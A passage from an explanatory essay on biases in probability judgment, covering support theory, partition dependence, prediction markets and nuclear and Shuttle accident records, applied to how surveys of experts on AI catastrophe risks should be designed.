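s(not A) = w_B × s(B) + w_C × s(C) + w_D × s(D).

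The overall w is then an average of these weights, in which alternatives with more support count for more. To explain why the weights might vary, they give the example of a popular incumbent who faces three challengers. A person asked whether the incumbent will win may compare reasons for winning with reasons for losing, such as a scandal, without considering what each challenger has to offer. If the question is whether the weakest challenger will win, the same person may consider the stronger candidates one at a time.

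In four experiments, Brenner and Koehler found that an alternative's weight seemed to depend on both the alternative itself and the bundle it was in. A model with such weights accounted for nearly all the variation in people's judgments. A single value of w might therefore correct the total for a catch-all, but it can't show which causes in the catch-all people have neglected most.

The incumbent example also suggests how an AI expert might go wrong. If asked how likely it is that a catastrophe would come from loss of control, the expert might think of reasons control could hold, such as better monitoring or slower deployment. Those are good reasons to lower the estimate, but thinking of them doesn't remind the expert of the other ways a catastrophe could happen.

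### When naming an example lowers the estimate

If support theory were right in all its details, naming more of what a catch-all contains could only raise its judged probability or leave it unchanged. Sometimes the probability does rise. In 1997, Rottenstreich and Tversky asked one group how likely it was that a trial would not end in a guilty verdict. Another group judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" and gave higher estimates, perhaps because the first group had not thought of a hung jury. But *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reports that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted an effect of this kind three times and observed it only twice.

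Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski tested how naming an atypical example affects probability judgments. They gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States short descriptions, such as one of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely Sarah was to hate "some types of pets". Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". The three questions are equivalent because tarantulas and horses are both types of pets, but only the tarantula is a typical example of a pet that a child might hate.

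| What the students saw | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2% |
| Typical example in the question | 57.3% |
| Untypical example in the question | 44.6% |
| Typical example in a word list beforehand | 55.1% |
| Untypical example in a word list beforehand | 55.0% |

Naming a typical example made almost no difference, but naming an untypical one lowered the estimate by nearly 12 percentage points. Each student answered eight questions, but the averages leave out one because people rated its supposedly untypical example as more typical than the other. The drop was clear when the researchers compared students and somewhat less certain when they compared questions, as expected with so few questions.

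Some students spent a minute memorizing a word list that included the tarantulas or the horses, then judged the question with no example in it. The lists hardly changed their estimates. So having an example in mind was not enough to change the answer, and the example had to be part of what they were judging. This is slightly at odds with Russo and Kolzow's finding about availability. Perhaps a reminder works only if people recognize it as a possible answer to the question, and they don't see a word from a memory test that way.

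*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found the same pattern. Listing typical examples had no effect on probability estimates, while listing untypical ones lowered them. For instance, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less probable than death from "a disease". Sloman and colleagues concluded that support theory cannot account for this in its current form.

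They propose that people interpret a category narrowly. The word "disease" brings typical diseases to mind, and people judge those. A list of examples replaces the typical diseases instead of adding to them. If the list includes only diseases that kill relatively few people, the estimate falls, even though "any other disease" still covers cancer and heart attacks. By the same logic, an atypical example supported by unusually strong evidence should raise the estimate.

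The Stanford experiment on college majors offers a little evidence for this idea. When students rated how closely a course related to the social sciences as a whole, their ratings were usually closer to the one for the best-matching major than to the average for all four majors. French literature scored 3.4 for the social sciences and 3.5 for sociology, its closest match. The students may have rated the whole category by thinking of one member.

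Examples can also lower an estimate by making the question harder to read. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which unpacking an event often made it seem less likely, especially when the details were already easy to bring to mind. People took the difficulty of the longer description as a sign that the event was improbable. Similarly, Ofir found that people gave a catch-all a lower probability after struggling to think of many reasons for it. These findings suggest that examples are most useful when they remind people of something they would otherwise have missed, and may do harm when they only repeat what everyone knows.

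Another exception affects questions with only two possible answers. Support theory implies that the probabilities for "yes" and "no" add up to 100%, but Macchi, Osherson and Krantz documented totals below 100% in 1999. Such judgments are superadditive, meaning that people judge the whole to be more probable than the sum of its parts. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments with totals above and below 100% and extends support theory to allow for both. So the 99% from the students in Toronto does not hold generally, and an analyst can't assume that whatever a question names will get too much probability.

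### Naming exotic AI scenarios

Survey designers might try to keep experts from underestimating the "other" category by mentioning some of the stranger ways AI could cause a disaster. These experiments suggest that the effect would depend on where in the survey those examples appear.

If a survey lists an exotic scenario separately, respondents have to give it a number, and they will probably assign it more probability than it would have contributed to "other". That could correct neglect, or overshoot if the scenario is very unlikely. Researchers would learn little about the scenarios that remain unlisted.

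Putting the same scenario inside the catch-all's label is riskier. Suppose the last line of a survey reads "other scenarios, such as an AI system founding a religion that turns violent". If people interpret the line narrowly, they will estimate only the chance of the violent religion, and the catch-all, which already tends to get too little probability, will get even less. A more ordinary example, such as hospitals, banks and power companies all relying on one AI system that fails, would be less likely to have this effect.

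The mix of examples matters too. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai ran four experiments with 1,115 people and found that, overall, people gave higher probabilities when the examples were diverse. One question asked how likely an Italian businessman was to travel in the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Another version named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. In a pilot with 86 people, the average for questions without examples fell between the averages for similar and diverse examples, so similar examples may be worse than none. A label that mentions three kinds of rogue AI could lead respondents to treat "other" as "other kinds of rogue AI" and leave out economic collapse, accidents and war.

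It is less clear how far the results on untypical examples apply to a catch-all. "Disease" has typical members that an odd example can push out of mind. After a survey has listed the best-known AI scenarios, "other" may bring little to mind, so even an example as odd as the violent religion would have little to displace. It might even raise the estimate by giving respondents something to think about. The danger is greater when the list omits a major scenario, because an odd example could then keep respondents from thinking of it. A survey could test this by randomly assigning respondents to see a bare "other", an "other" with one exotic example, or an "other" with several plausible and dissimilar ones.

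## How the number of listed categories pulls probabilities toward equal shares

In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen suggest that people start by giving every category they see an equal share of the probability, then adjust the shares too little to fit their beliefs. This can make a catch-all category too small or too large, whereas forgetting or discounting unlisted causes can only make it too small.

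The ignorance prior gives each of n categories an equal probability of 1/n, which is about 14% on a car tree with seven branches and 25% on one with four. If people's estimates stay too close to this prior, they depend partly on how the possibilities were divided into categories. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

Experiments and betting markets both show this pull toward equal shares, and it is strongest when people know little about the subject. It can't by itself explain the results from the pruned car fault trees, because students and mechanics gave "all other problems" even less than an equal share.

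### How the pull changes a reported share

A simple formula captures the idea:

reported probability = λ/n + (1 − λ) × underlying belief.

Here λ (lambda) is the weight a person puts on equal shares. It ranges from 0, for someone who reports exactly what they believe, to 1, for someone who ignores their beliefs and splits the probability evenly. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) uses a linear model of this kind in work on reducing partition dependence.

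Suppose a survey has six categories and λ is 0.4. Each category then gets 0.4/6, or 6.7 percentage points, regardless of how likely the respondent thinks it is. Someone who believes the catch-all has a 40% probability reports 6.7 + 0.6 × 40, or about 31%. Someone who believes it has a 5% probability reports 6.7 + 0.6 × 5, or about 10%, about twice their actual belief.

With six categories, an equal share is about 17%. The pull toward equal shares lowers the catch-all's reported probability if it should be above that level and raises it if it should be below. The table shows what people would report, with λ still at 0.4, if the survey's designer split or merged the named scenarios without changing what the catch-all covers.

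| Believed share of the catch-all | 3 categories | 6 categories | 12 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 31% | 27% |
| 20% | 25% | 19% | 15% |
| 5% | 16% | 10% | 6% |

Splitting a category can also change which named scenario looks most likely. For example, experts might believe that, if AI causes a catastrophe, the chances are 40% for loss of control, 30% for misuse, 20% for war and 10% for anything else. Given those four categories, they might report 34%, 28%, 22% and 16%. If the designer replaces "misuse" with separate lines for cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and propaganda, those three get a combined 38%, while loss of control falls to 31% and "other" to 13%. Misuse now looks more likely than loss of control, although the experts' beliefs haven't changed.

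### Experiments with stock indexes and decision analysts

*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes an experiment by Fox and Clemen in which business students who had studied probability and decision trees estimated where the NASDAQ and the Jakarta Stock Index would close at the end of the year. One set of answer choices had a single range up to 4,000 and three ranges above it, while the other had three ranges up to 4,000 and one above. The last digit of each student's phone number determined which set they used for the NASDAQ, and they used the other set for Jakarta.

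In another experiment, the participants were specialists who belonged to the Decision Analysis Society, some of them scholars and others practitioners, and they estimated how many members it would have in five years. Half of them saw a list of five ranges, one of which was "more than 1,000," while the other half saw a list in which four of the five ranges were above 1,000.

| Outcome | Median when it was one line | Median total when it was several lines | λ that fits both answers |
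|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25% | 75% | 1 |
| NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 12% | 27% | 0.25 |

The last column comes from applying the formula to the medians. For the NASDAQ, the equal share was 25% with one line and 75% with three, a difference of 50 points. The students' median answers differed by 25 points, half as much, so λ is 0.5.

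The Jakarta answers were exactly the equal shares. The median student rated their knowledge of that index at 0 out of 10, compared with 7 for the NASDAQ, so knowledge seems to have weakened the pull toward equal shares without removing it. The decision analysts did better still, but their answers more than doubled when the outcome was listed on four lines instead of one. By the formula, they believed the chance of more than 1,000 members was about 9%. If so, the 12% they gave the single line was slightly too high.

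Forgetting is a poor explanation for these results, because everyone knows there are numbers between 1,000 and 2,000. The ranges also have exact boundaries, so the students couldn't have been confused about which numbers belonged in which range. The decision analysts may have taken the ranges as a hint about the society's likely size, but that is less plausible for the students, who could see that a phone number had determined which ranges went with which index.

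Fox, Ratner and Lieb tested the hint explanation by asking people to divide university financial aid among six brackets of family income. They told participants that the brackets were arbitrary and that they could put 0% or 100% in any of them. Families with incomes up to $75,000 got 96% of the aid when that range was split into five of the six brackets, but 48% when it was a single bracket. People were dividing money, not probability, so the result only shows that a warning may not be enough to stop the pull toward equal shares.

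Fox and Clemen also tested the role of memory more directly. They asked how likely it was that a school other than Wharton would rank first in *Business Week*'s next list of business schools. Spelling this out as "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school other than Wharton" did not raise the estimates, but giving each of those schools its own line raised their total. Similarly, in the car experiment, splitting a branch mattered much more than adding detail beneath it.

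That is hard to reconcile with the memory account but not with support theory, which allows separate estimates for the parts to add up to more than an estimate for the whole. The schools were famous, though, and a reminder could still matter for causes that come to mind less easily, as Russo and Kolzow's fault-tree experiment suggests.

In an experiment by See, Fox and Rottenstreich, people watched objects flash on a screen, each in one of four shapes and one of two colors, and then estimated how often each shape and color had appeared. These estimates could be checked against the true frequencies, and they leaned toward 1/4 for shapes and 1/2 for colors. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb report that this partition dependence shrank considerably but did not disappear when the objects appeared more often and more slowly.

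AI experts can't learn how common each kind of AI catastrophe is in this way. If their λ, the weight they give to equal shares, is close to 1, their answers mostly reflect the number of categories in the survey, and a funder would learn little about the risks from them. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of experts lists that divide the same scenarios into different categories.

### What equal shares can't explain in the car trees

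Fox and Clemen argue that memory and unclear categories don't fully explain partition dependence, but a pull toward equal shares also leaves some of the pruning results unexplained.

Judging by the answers to the full tree, "all other problems" should have received 47% on the no-ignition tree, where an equal share was 25%. A student who mixed the two would have given a figure between 25% and 47%, but the students' average was 14%. On the no-battery tree, mixing would have produced a figure between 25% and 61%, and the average was 23%. For the mechanics, the range would have been 25% to 44%, and their average was 22%. All three averages are below 25%, the lowest figure that a pull toward equal shares could produce, so something else must have reduced the probability given to the catch-all.

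Forgetting or discounting could have done that. If either reduced a student's belief below 25%, the pull toward equal shares would have raised the reported catch-all probability and made the error look smaller. For instance, if λ was 0.2, students who reported 14% believed the probability was about 11%.

A pull toward equal shares doesn't fit the results for the no-battery tree even if people don't treat "all other problems" as a category, and instead start with a third for each of the three named branches and nothing for the rest. To reduce 61% to 23%, λ would have to be about 0.62, and every named branch would then get at least 21%, but mischief got 7%.

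The gains in the named branches don't fit the formula either. Cutting a tree from seven branches to four raises the equal share by 11 points, so under the formula the remaining named branches should all gain the same amount, at most 11 points each. On the no-ignition tree, the battery gained 17 points, the fuel system 12 and other engine problems 4.

The house officers' probabilities for the actress with abdominal pain fit better. On the short list, the equal share was 33%, and they gave "none of the above" 50% when the long list implied 69%. A λ of about 0.57 would produce the whole 19-point shortfall without any forgetting. But it would also have raised each of the two named diagnoses by 9 or 10 points, and gastroenteritis gained about 15 while ectopic pregnancy gained about 4.

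### Changing the wording of a single question

Categories can affect probability judgments even when they aren't listed. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Fox and Rottenstreich changed only the wording of a question. They asked some students at the University of Chicago how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and the median answer was 30%. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, and the median was 15%.

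Both questions are about the same event. Fox and Rottenstreich think the wording that starts with Sunday leads people to consider two possibilities, that Sunday is the hottest day or that it isn't, so they start from 1/2. They think the other wording brings all seven days to mind, so people start from 1/7.

To check whether the seven-day wording just makes any event sound less likely, Fox and Rottenstreich used a question for which that wording should raise the answer. They asked for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so the equal share is 71% with the seven-day wording and 50% with the yes-or-no wording. The average answers were 72% and 61%, respectively.

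These experiments were small. The four that Ding and Feldman (2025) later repeated in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* had between 42 and 144 people each. Ding and Feldman recruited 603 Americans online, and each person answered all the questions in one style of wording. The table gives the medians.

| Event | Yes-or-no wording | Wording that brings the whole set to mind | Equal share for the whole set |
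|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is next week's hottest day | 24% | 15% | 14% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| IBM's stock rises most among the 30 in the Dow Jones index | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| An applicant gets one of 10 job offers for 100 applicants | 70% | 50% | 10% |

Every difference is in the predicted direction, but the one for IBM could easily be due to chance. Most of the effects were weaker than in 2003. Answers to the job question show that people also used other information. They had read part of a letter describing the applicant as bright and hardworking, and the median answer was far above 10% even with the wording that should have reminded them of the other applicants.

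The clearest failure to replicate involved a choice between a sure payment and a gamble on one stock being the best performer in the Dow Jones index. In 2003, 23% of people gambled when given the yes-or-no wording, compared with 11% given the other wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, a small difference in the opposite direction. The original experiment paid out on some people's choices and the replication did not, which may have affected the results.

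Ding and Feldman call their replication mostly successful because the effect appeared in three of the four experiments. They counted one of those three, which had three separate questions, as a success because two of the questions showed the effect. They settled on this rule after seeing the data, and one of the two questions, about lacrosse, passed only one of the two main statistical tests. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as "mixed". There is good evidence that wording can shift the probabilities people state, but much weaker evidence that it changes what they do.

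Equal shares might also explain why the Tel Aviv physicians' four estimates for a heart attack patient added up to 164%, but only if the physicians relied on equal shares much less for death in hospital than for the other outcomes, perhaps because they knew more about it. If a question about one outcome makes people start from 1/2, four answers would total 200% with no adjustment, and a λ of 0.64 gives 164%. But with the same λ for every outcome, no average could be below 32%, and the physicians put the chance of dying in hospital at 14%. Even a total of 134%, the bottom of the confidence interval, would imply averages of at least 17%.

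### Whether trading for money removes the effect

Survey respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell assets that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. An asset that pays $1 and trades at 30 cents implies a probability of 30%, and anyone who knows that this probability is wrong can profit by trading. Economists therefore often expect markets to correct individual errors.

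*How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) looked for partition dependence in four kinds of market. In the laboratory, 192 people traded assets on financial, sports and weather events. The researchers divided the possible values of each event into four intervals, then merged the two lowest for one trading group and the two highest for another, so both groups had three assets.

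The Journalist's Resource, in its summary of the study, gives the prices for a question about the temperature in Münster, Germany. In one group, the asset for 20 to 23.9 degrees Celsius traded at 35% and the one for 24 degrees or more at 50%, or 85% in total. In the other group, a single asset for 20 degrees or more traded at 71%. On average, the separate assets together cost 27 points more than the merged one for financial events, 23 for sports and 15 for weather.

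If the traders had relied only on equal shares, the gap would have been 33 points, since two of the three assets would be worth 67% and one would be worth 33%. The average gaps correspond to a λ of about 0.8 for finance, 0.7 for sports and 0.45 for weather. So trading did not remove the effect, though it may have reduced it. Testing that would require comparing the traders with people who answered the same questions without trading.

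Traders may have had little chance to profit from the inconsistency, because it was between two groups that traded separately, and nobody could buy in one and sell in the other. Within a group, traders could make money if the prices of all three assets did not add up to 100%.

In a longer experiment, 456 players bet over several weeks on how many games four basketball teams would win in the NBA playoffs and how many goals four football teams would score in the World Cup. The players gave higher probabilities when intervals were listed separately than when they were merged, by a median of 20 percentage points for basketball and 15 for football. These figures come from stated beliefs, so they don't measure how far prices were wrong, but they suggest that the players were still biased after weeks of betting.

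The other two sets of data came from real markets, where nobody had varied the categories. In 153 markets on four economic indicators, prices predicted the indicators reasonably well but leaned toward equal probabilities for all the intervals. The traders included well-informed people at major financial institutions, according to Caltech's news release on the study, *Psychology Influences Markets*. Because no second group traded on different intervals, it is hard to rule out other reasons for this pattern, such as traders liking cheap bets on unlikely outcomes.

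The number of horses varies naturally from race to race. In data on 6.3 million starts from 1992 to 2001, bettors treated long shots as more likely to win when fewer horses ran. A pull toward equal shares would have that effect. With a λ of 0.05, a horse with a 2% chance of winning would seem to have a 2.9% chance in a field of five and a 2.3% chance in a field of twelve. A fondness for long shots would explain why people bet too much on them, but not why they do so more when the field is small. Small races may also differ from large ones in other ways that affect betting.

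Sonnemann and colleagues concede that a specialized theory might explain the results in any one of these settings, but argue that no alternative explains all four. That is a reasonable argument for a pull toward equal shares, although most of the support comes from the two experiments. None of the markets had a vague category like "all other problems". Traders knew exactly what even an open-ended category like "24 degrees or more" covered, so the markets don't show whether having money at stake would make people remember causes that a list leaves out.

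### Observations that would separate the accounts

To tell forgetting, discounting and equal shares apart, researchers would need situations in which they lead to different answers.

One way to separate the two explanations is to have respondents read about several unlisted causes before the survey, without adding those causes to the list. This should raise the probability they give to "other" if they had underestimated it because the causes didn't come to mind, but not if they were drawn toward equal shares for each listed category. The business school experiment found no rise, but a better test would use causes that most respondents would not have thought of.

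Another test is to include a branch that deserves almost no probability. A car tree could include "struck by a meteorite", with a note that this branch was picked at random from a long list of possible causes. People who judge each branch by the evidence should give it close to 0%, while people with a λ of 0.4 would give it about 6% on a seven-branch tree. Multiplying the branch's share by the number of branches would give a rough estimate of λ for any group, including AI experts.

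Pruning can also help if researchers look at the named branches as well as the catch-all. If people are pulled toward equal shares, every branch left on the list should gain the same number of points. Support theory predicts that those branches should all grow by the same proportion if people discount the catch-all. The 1978 results don't settle the matter, because the no-ignition tree is closer to proportional growth and the no-battery tree fits neither pattern.

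The most direct test would use a small catch-all category whose true share the researchers know. They could show people a long series of shapes in which five common shapes make up 97% and various rare ones make up the other 3%, then ask for the share of each common shape and of "all other shapes". If people forget or discount the rare shapes, their answers for "all other shapes" should be below 3%, but if they start from equal shares and adjust too little, their answers should be above 3%, averaging about 8% with a λ of 0.4.

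## What accident records show about causes left out of risk analyses

The only evidence that the pruned car trees were wrong came from the full tree, and the students who filled in the full tree were also guessing. Accident records are a better check. Engineers have published failure probabilities for nuclear reactors and spacecraft since the 1970s, long enough to compare some of them with what happened.

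Many early risk estimates were too low. Commercial reactors have suffered core melts about four times as often as a 1975 US study predicted. Later NASA research found that the Space Shuttle, by the time of the 1986 Challenger disaster, was about five times as dangerous as a detailed analysis at the time would have suggested. Much of the shortfall in these estimates came from causes that engineers knew about but thought unlikely, so the ratios don't measure the size of a missing "other" category.

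### Three ways a total can come out too low

Analysts may leave a cause off the list, give a listed cause too low a probability, or treat several failures as independent when a single event can cause them all. Only a missing cause belongs in the catch-all, so only the first error resembles what the students did with the pruned trees.

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), a report from US regulators, defines "completeness uncertainty" as uncertainty from contributors to risk that the model does not account for. An analysis might leave out earthquakes, or accidents that start while the reactor is shut down. Analysts also tend to omit aging equipment and bad management because they don't agree on how to model them.

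Uncertainty about the number assigned to a listed cause, such as a pump's failure rate, is "parameter uncertainty". Dependence between failures falls mostly under "model uncertainty", which covers the choice of how to represent the plant, including how to treat failures with a common cause.

Whether a cause is missing or underrated depends on the level of detail you consider. Suppose a fault tree has a branch for "operators turn off the cooling water", but the analyst who estimated its probability never considered that misleading gauges could lead operators to do this. The branch is listed with too low a probability, and misleading gauges are missing from the level below it.

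### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

In March 1972, Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, proposed using fault trees to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, was persuaded but troubled, and wondered whether they dared attempt it yet. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by then the regulator, released the final study in October 1975. Rasmussen's team put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

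A reactor's parts can fail in perhaps billions of combinations, so the team had to pick a small number that seemed to matter. Critics worried about omissions had an obvious reason to question this selection. In 1977 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the study in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors*. The group objected in a later report that reactor risk assessments assume plant workers make far fewer mistakes than experience shows. This objection is about a cause the assessments underrated, so adding more causes to them wouldn't address it.

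The NRC asked a group that included critics and defenders of the study to review it. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found errors of all three kinds.

The group thought that no tree could be mathematically complete, and that the useful question was whether the omissions were small. It called an omission significant if it would at least double the risk. Nobody had demonstrated one that large in the three years since the study, but some members had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Some concluded that unidentified accident paths might multiply the estimate by a small factor at most, and not by ten. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could support such confidence for a system as complex as a reactor.

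Their example of an underrated cause was a failure of the emergency shutdown system. NRC staff knew of one such failure, discovered during a test in Germany, in 659 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). With monthly tests, a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance of the system being out of order when needed was about

1/659 × 2/52 ≈ 0.00006.

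That is four to five times the study's figure, although it relies on a single failure.

The worst treatment of dependence involved control rods, which slide into the core to stop the nuclear reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighboring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, the probability for all three would be 10⁻¹². If one failure in every hundred took the other rods with it, the probability would be 10⁻⁶. The team settled on the geometric mean of the two:

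√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The calculation already included all three rods, so adding a catch-all category would not have corrected the estimate.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 is harder to classify. It disabled several safety systems that were meant to back each other up. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves, and the only pump still adding water was too small to be enough in the long run. They repaired the valves in time. Lewis and colleagues judged that a reader of the study would not have recognized fire as an important cause of accidents, so in that sense the study missed a cause. But the fire was dangerous because the equipment failures were not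 independent. The last four valves, for instance, failed together because they shared an air tank that ran empty.

The review also found errors that made the risk look too high. Staff at Browns Ferry saved the reactor by improvising, but the study's main calculations did not account for that kind of improvisation. Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were sure that the stated margin of error, a factor of 5 either way, was too narrow.

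Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared the review with the power industry's own assessments, was more definite. It concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, and that any underestimate was by a factor of less than 4.

### Three core melts in 15,080 reactor-years

A reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, six months after Lewis and colleagues delivered their report. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, counted these three accidents in the 15,080 reactor-years that commercial reactors worldwide had accumulated by the end of 2012. That is about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate predicted in 1975.

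They then counted only the accidents that came from known risks, which left Fukushima. At Three Mile Island, the operators lacked adequate instruments to diagnose the problem. Rasmussen's team had estimated the chance that emergency cooling water would not reach the core, but had not allowed for poor instruments. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that existing risk analyses did not cover. Without those two accidents, the rate drops to about 1 in 15,000, close to the prediction.

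On this reading, the listed causes had roughly the right probability, and unlisted causes accounted for two of the three accidents. That would make the "other" category large, roughly as expected by the reviewers who thought unidentified paths would multiply the risk by a small factor. But three accidents are too few to estimate the share precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%.

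The factor of 4 is also shaky. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the expected number of core melts in 15,080 reactor-years is 0.75, and three or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The observed rate also lies within the study's margin of error, which Lewis and colleagues called too narrow. The prediction was also a median. If the factor of 5 marks the middle 90% of the lognormal distribution the team used (a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale), then the mean was about 1 in 12,000, and the observed rate is only two and a half times the mean.

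Other ways of counting give a higher ratio. Benjamin and colleagues treat Fukushima as one accident because a single event set it off. Counting its three meltdowns separately would bring the total to five and the ratio to between six and seven. They also note that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, at ten times the predicted rate. They suggest a range of 4 to 10 for the ratio. The upper end is hard to defend, because a count that stops soon after an accident tends to exaggerate the danger.

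Rasmussen's team examined two American reactors in detail and extended the results to about a hundred, but Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a very different design. It is odd to fault a study of American reactors for omitting a Soviet operator's mistakes. Still, excluding Chernobyl when judging the study's predictions because nobody had analyzed it would hide the kind of surprise that matters here.

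The unlisted share has probably shrunk since then. The NRC studies "precursors", events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. In one review of a decade of precursors at US plants, it identified no new ways for components to fail. This is reassuring about pumps and valves, but the surprises at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had more to do with people than with equipment.

### How dangerous the early Shuttle flights were

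Benjamin and colleagues wanted to know how much NASA should add to a calculated risk to cover "unknown and underappreciated" causes. An underappreciated cause is one that people have identified without realizing how likely it is. They had an unusually long series of estimates for the Shuttle.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Co., using engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
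| 1983 | R. K. Weatherwax of SERA Inc., using more failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house analysis, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | An unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full analyses after the Columbia accident | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| In hindsight | Estimate for the first flight, in 1981 | 1 in 12 |

The hindsight figure of 1 in 12 comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a study that applied 30 years of flight experience and a modern risk model to earlier versions of the Shuttle. The 1982 estimate was too low by a factor of at least 80, and the 1983 estimate by a factor of about 3. Later estimates are not comparable with 1 in 12 because NASA had made the Shuttle safer by then.

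To separate out the unknown and underappreciated causes, Benjamin and colleagues imagined that the two fatal accidents had never happened. In the hindsight model, they replaced the high early probabilities for solid rocket failure, which destroyed Challenger, and for debris strikes during ascent, which fatally damaged Columbia, with present-day values. Just before the Challenger flight, the full risk was about five times the risk that remained after this change. By the 87th flight, it was about three times as high.

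Both Shuttle accidents had causes that engineers knew about but NASA underrated. Engineers knew before 1986 that the rubber O-rings sealing the rocket joints could fail in cold weather, and they knew before 2003 that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. A string of successful flights had made NASA overconfident about both. The factor of 5 therefore measures how badly people can underrate a known cause, and it isn't evidence that a list of Shuttle hazards needed a large catch-all category.

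Here is how the accidents and near-accidents sort by type of error.

| Event | Missing cause | Underrated cause | Ignored dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | Partly (fire) | – | Yes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Partly (poor instruments) | Yes | – |
| Challenger, 1986 | No | Yes | – |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | – | – |
| Columbia, 2003 | No | Yes | – |
| Fukushima, 2011 | No | Possibly | Yes |

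Fukushima is in the last column because a tsunami knocked out backup power for several reactors at once. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues included tsunamis in a short list of events that could disable many systems together. Benjamin and colleagues concede that some people would say the risk of an accident like Fukushima was underappreciated, but they see no way to tell from one such accident. Chernobyl is the only accident in the table that clearly had a cause the risk analyses left out.

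### NASA's margin for new systems

The remaining evidence comes from rockets. Among 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998, 28% of the early launches failed (21 of 75, counting the first five launches of each system that had made that many). Over all launches to 1999, the rate was about 7%. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a curve to the early failures of three rocket families and to the Shuttle's estimated risk:

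risk at flight x = initial risk × e^(−0.018x).

Under this formula, the risk halves about every 40 flights and falls to about a tenth of its initial level after 125. The researchers think the pace was similar across programs because engineers fixed each unexpected problem as soon as it appeared.

They use these histories to propose a "margin ratio", which is the extra risk to allow for unknown and underappreciated causes divided by the risk from known causes. The right-hand column gives that extra risk as a share of the total risk.

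| Circumstances | Margin ratio | Extra risk as share of total |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights or equivalent, with risk leveling off | 0 | 0% |
| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety first | about 1 | 50% |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety first | about 2 | 67% |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety | about 4 | 80% |
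| New technology pushed well beyond experience, extreme time pressure, safety a low priority | up to 9 | 90% |

For example, if NASA would accept at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew and the margin ratio is 4, the known risks should add up to no more than 1 in 500. NASA's safety advisers had asked for a "healthy margin" of this kind for the Orion capsule and its rocket.

An analyst who multiplies the known risk, rather than adding a fixed amount, assumes that known and unknown risks rise and fall together. Benjamin and colleagues argue that safety measures often protect against more than their original target. After Columbia, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the same pictures could reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. But they admit that a narrow fix wouldn't provide this wider protection. If engineers halve the known risk by strengthening one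 part, the formula also halves the allowance for surprises, even though surprises are no less likely.

### How much weight the ratios can bear

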